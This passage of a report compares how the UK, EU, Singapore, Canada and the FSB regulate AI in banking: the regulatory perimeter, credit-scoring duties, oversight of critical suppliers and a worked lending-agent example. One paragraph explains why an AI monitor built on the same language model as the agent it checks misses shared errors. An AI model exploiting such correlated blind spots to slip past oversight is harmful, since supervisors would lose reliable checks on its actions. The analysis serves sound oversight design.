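Two of the seven recommendations, as listed by Retail Banker International, are to adapt the regulatory perimeter (the boundary between activities that need the FCA's authorization and those that don't) and to strengthen coordination across the system. HSF Kramer, a law firm, lists the others:

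- monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules
- expand the FCA's AI Lab
- lay the foundations for agentic finance
- use AI agents in supervision
- develop a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability

The perimeter is probably the most urgent issue. A general-purpose chatbot that tells people which loan to take may influence more borrowers than any broker, but the Consumer Duty doesn't bind its developer unless the developer needs authorization. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* puts the FCA's timetable for reviewing the perimeter at three to six months and says the Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime will not change. The law firm also expected a publication on good and poor practice before the end of 2026.

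That publication would address part of the committee's complaint. The committee had the better argument on guidance, since an executive who is personally liable for an AI system needs some idea of what counts as reasonable care. The case for new rules was weaker, because the Consumer Duty already binds firms whatever tools they use.

### The European Union: a statute that sorts AI by use

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sets duties according to what a system is for. Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* explains that assessing individuals' creditworthiness is one of the Act's high-risk uses. Fraud detection and scoring companies that apply for loans are exempt.

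Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document it, build in logs and human oversight, and assess its compliance before launch. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't define AI agents, but credit scoring is a high-risk use whether an agent or a conventional model does it. Unlike the US model guidance, the Act therefore treats the two alike.

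Classifying AI systems by use leaves gaps. An agent that moves customers' money isn't on the EU's high-risk list, even though it could do more damage within hours than a flawed credit score. EU banks have to look to payments and resilience law for rules on such agents.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because technical standards weren't ready, and lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and give documentation to companies that build on their models, which is more information than most American banks can get by contract.

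The European Banking Authority (EBA) did the kind of review that American agencies have mostly only discussed. It compared the EU AI Act's requirements for credit scoring with banking and payments laws and found no significant contradictions, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA factsheet on implications of EU AI Act for banking and payments* (2025). The laws included those on capital, consumer credit, mortgages and payment services. The EBA saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise old ones, the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reports, and planned to spend 2026 and 2027 promoting a common approach among national supervisors.

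"No contradictions" means that a bank can obey both sets of law, but obeying one doesn't necessarily satisfy the other. Some compliance with banking law does count under the Act. For example, good internal governance under banking law counts toward the Act's requirement for a quality management system. Data may be harder for banks. According to the law firm Linklaters, the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, found only a few examples of banks effectively adapting their data standards to AI.

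### Overseeing critical suppliers directly

In Canada and Singapore, as in the United States, banks are primarily responsible for protecting themselves against bad suppliers. Under the MAS guidelines, firms are accountable for the AI in their services even when someone else develops or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The EU and the UK also hold firms responsible, but have given regulators powers over the most important suppliers as well.

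The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. Under it, European authorities designate critical technology suppliers and can demand documents from them, inspect their premises and make recommendations. The first 19, named in November 2025, include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day. The penalty doesn't apply to ignoring a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the supplier, but that threat is least believable when every bank depends on the supplier.

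Since January 2025, British regulators have had similar powers over any supplier the Treasury designates as critical. A year later the Treasury had designated none, and the Treasury Committee urged it to start with the major AI and cloud providers. The findings of the FCA's Mills Review strengthen the committee's argument. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports the review's conclusion that supervision can't remain firm-by-firm when firms share the same AI.

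Both regimes focus on resilience. An inspector can ask whether a cloud company could survive losing a data center, which no small bank could find out alone. The regimes do much less about a model that stays online but gives wrong answers.

### What the Financial Stability Board recommended

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, including the US Treasury, Federal Reserve and SEC. Its recommendations are not binding. In October 2025, the FSB found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data.

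On June 10, 2026, the FSB (2026) proposed 12 sound practices covering firm-wide governance and the stages of developing and using AI. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards, including against the risks of AI agents. TechInformed reported that a final version was due in October.

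The FSB's recommendations on human oversight reflect the limits of what people can review at scale, and point banks toward using AI to monitor AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. This is realistic for a bank whose agents take thousands of actions an hour, but it depends on the monitor making different mistakes from the agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a week, and a monitor catches 80% of the errors it can recognize. If both rely on the same language model and share the misunderstanding behind half of the errors, the monitor can recognize only the other 50 and will catch 40 of them.

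### One lending agent in four jurisdictions

Suppose a large bank in each jurisdiction builds the same AI agent to handle personal loan applications. The agent reads payslips with another company's language model, estimates the chance of default with a machine-learning model, and approves or refuses small loans without human involvement.

In Canada, the bank would have to identify the models in this chain, including the rented one. The agent's autonomy and its effect on customers would point to a high risk rating. Someone independent of the developers would review the agent, someone with authority would approve it, and the bank would need a plan for making loans without it. OSFI wouldn't require a person to approve each loan, but it expects banks to consider alternative controls for autonomous models. An older version of E-23 applies until May 2027.

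By October 2027, the Singaporean bank would rate the agent's materiality and make someone clearly responsible for it. By October 2028, it would also need controls across the agent's life cycle, from data and testing to monitoring. The bank would be accountable for its own mistakes and for the rented model's misreadings. It should probably adopt SAFR's checks on each decision, but it could choose another method.

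A British bank's main duties would apply from the day of launch. If the bank uses its own models for capital, the PRA's principles apply, and a senior manager must take responsibility for model risk. Under the Consumer Duty, the bank would monitor results for different groups of customers, including vulnerable ones. British equality law prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. Under data protection law, an applicant refused by the agent could contest the decision and ask for a person to review it.

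The EU bank would face the most requirements. Because it built the agent for credit decisions, it would count as the provider of a high-risk system even though it rents the language model. It would have to complete the compliance assessment, register the system, assess the effect on fundamental rights and tell applicants that they are dealing with high-risk AI. Revised consumer credit rules, which apply from November 20, 2026, also entitle borrowers to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

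In the EU, a system already in use before December 2027 is generally exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore save itself much work by launching an AI agent early and then leaving it unchanged, even when it needs a redesign.
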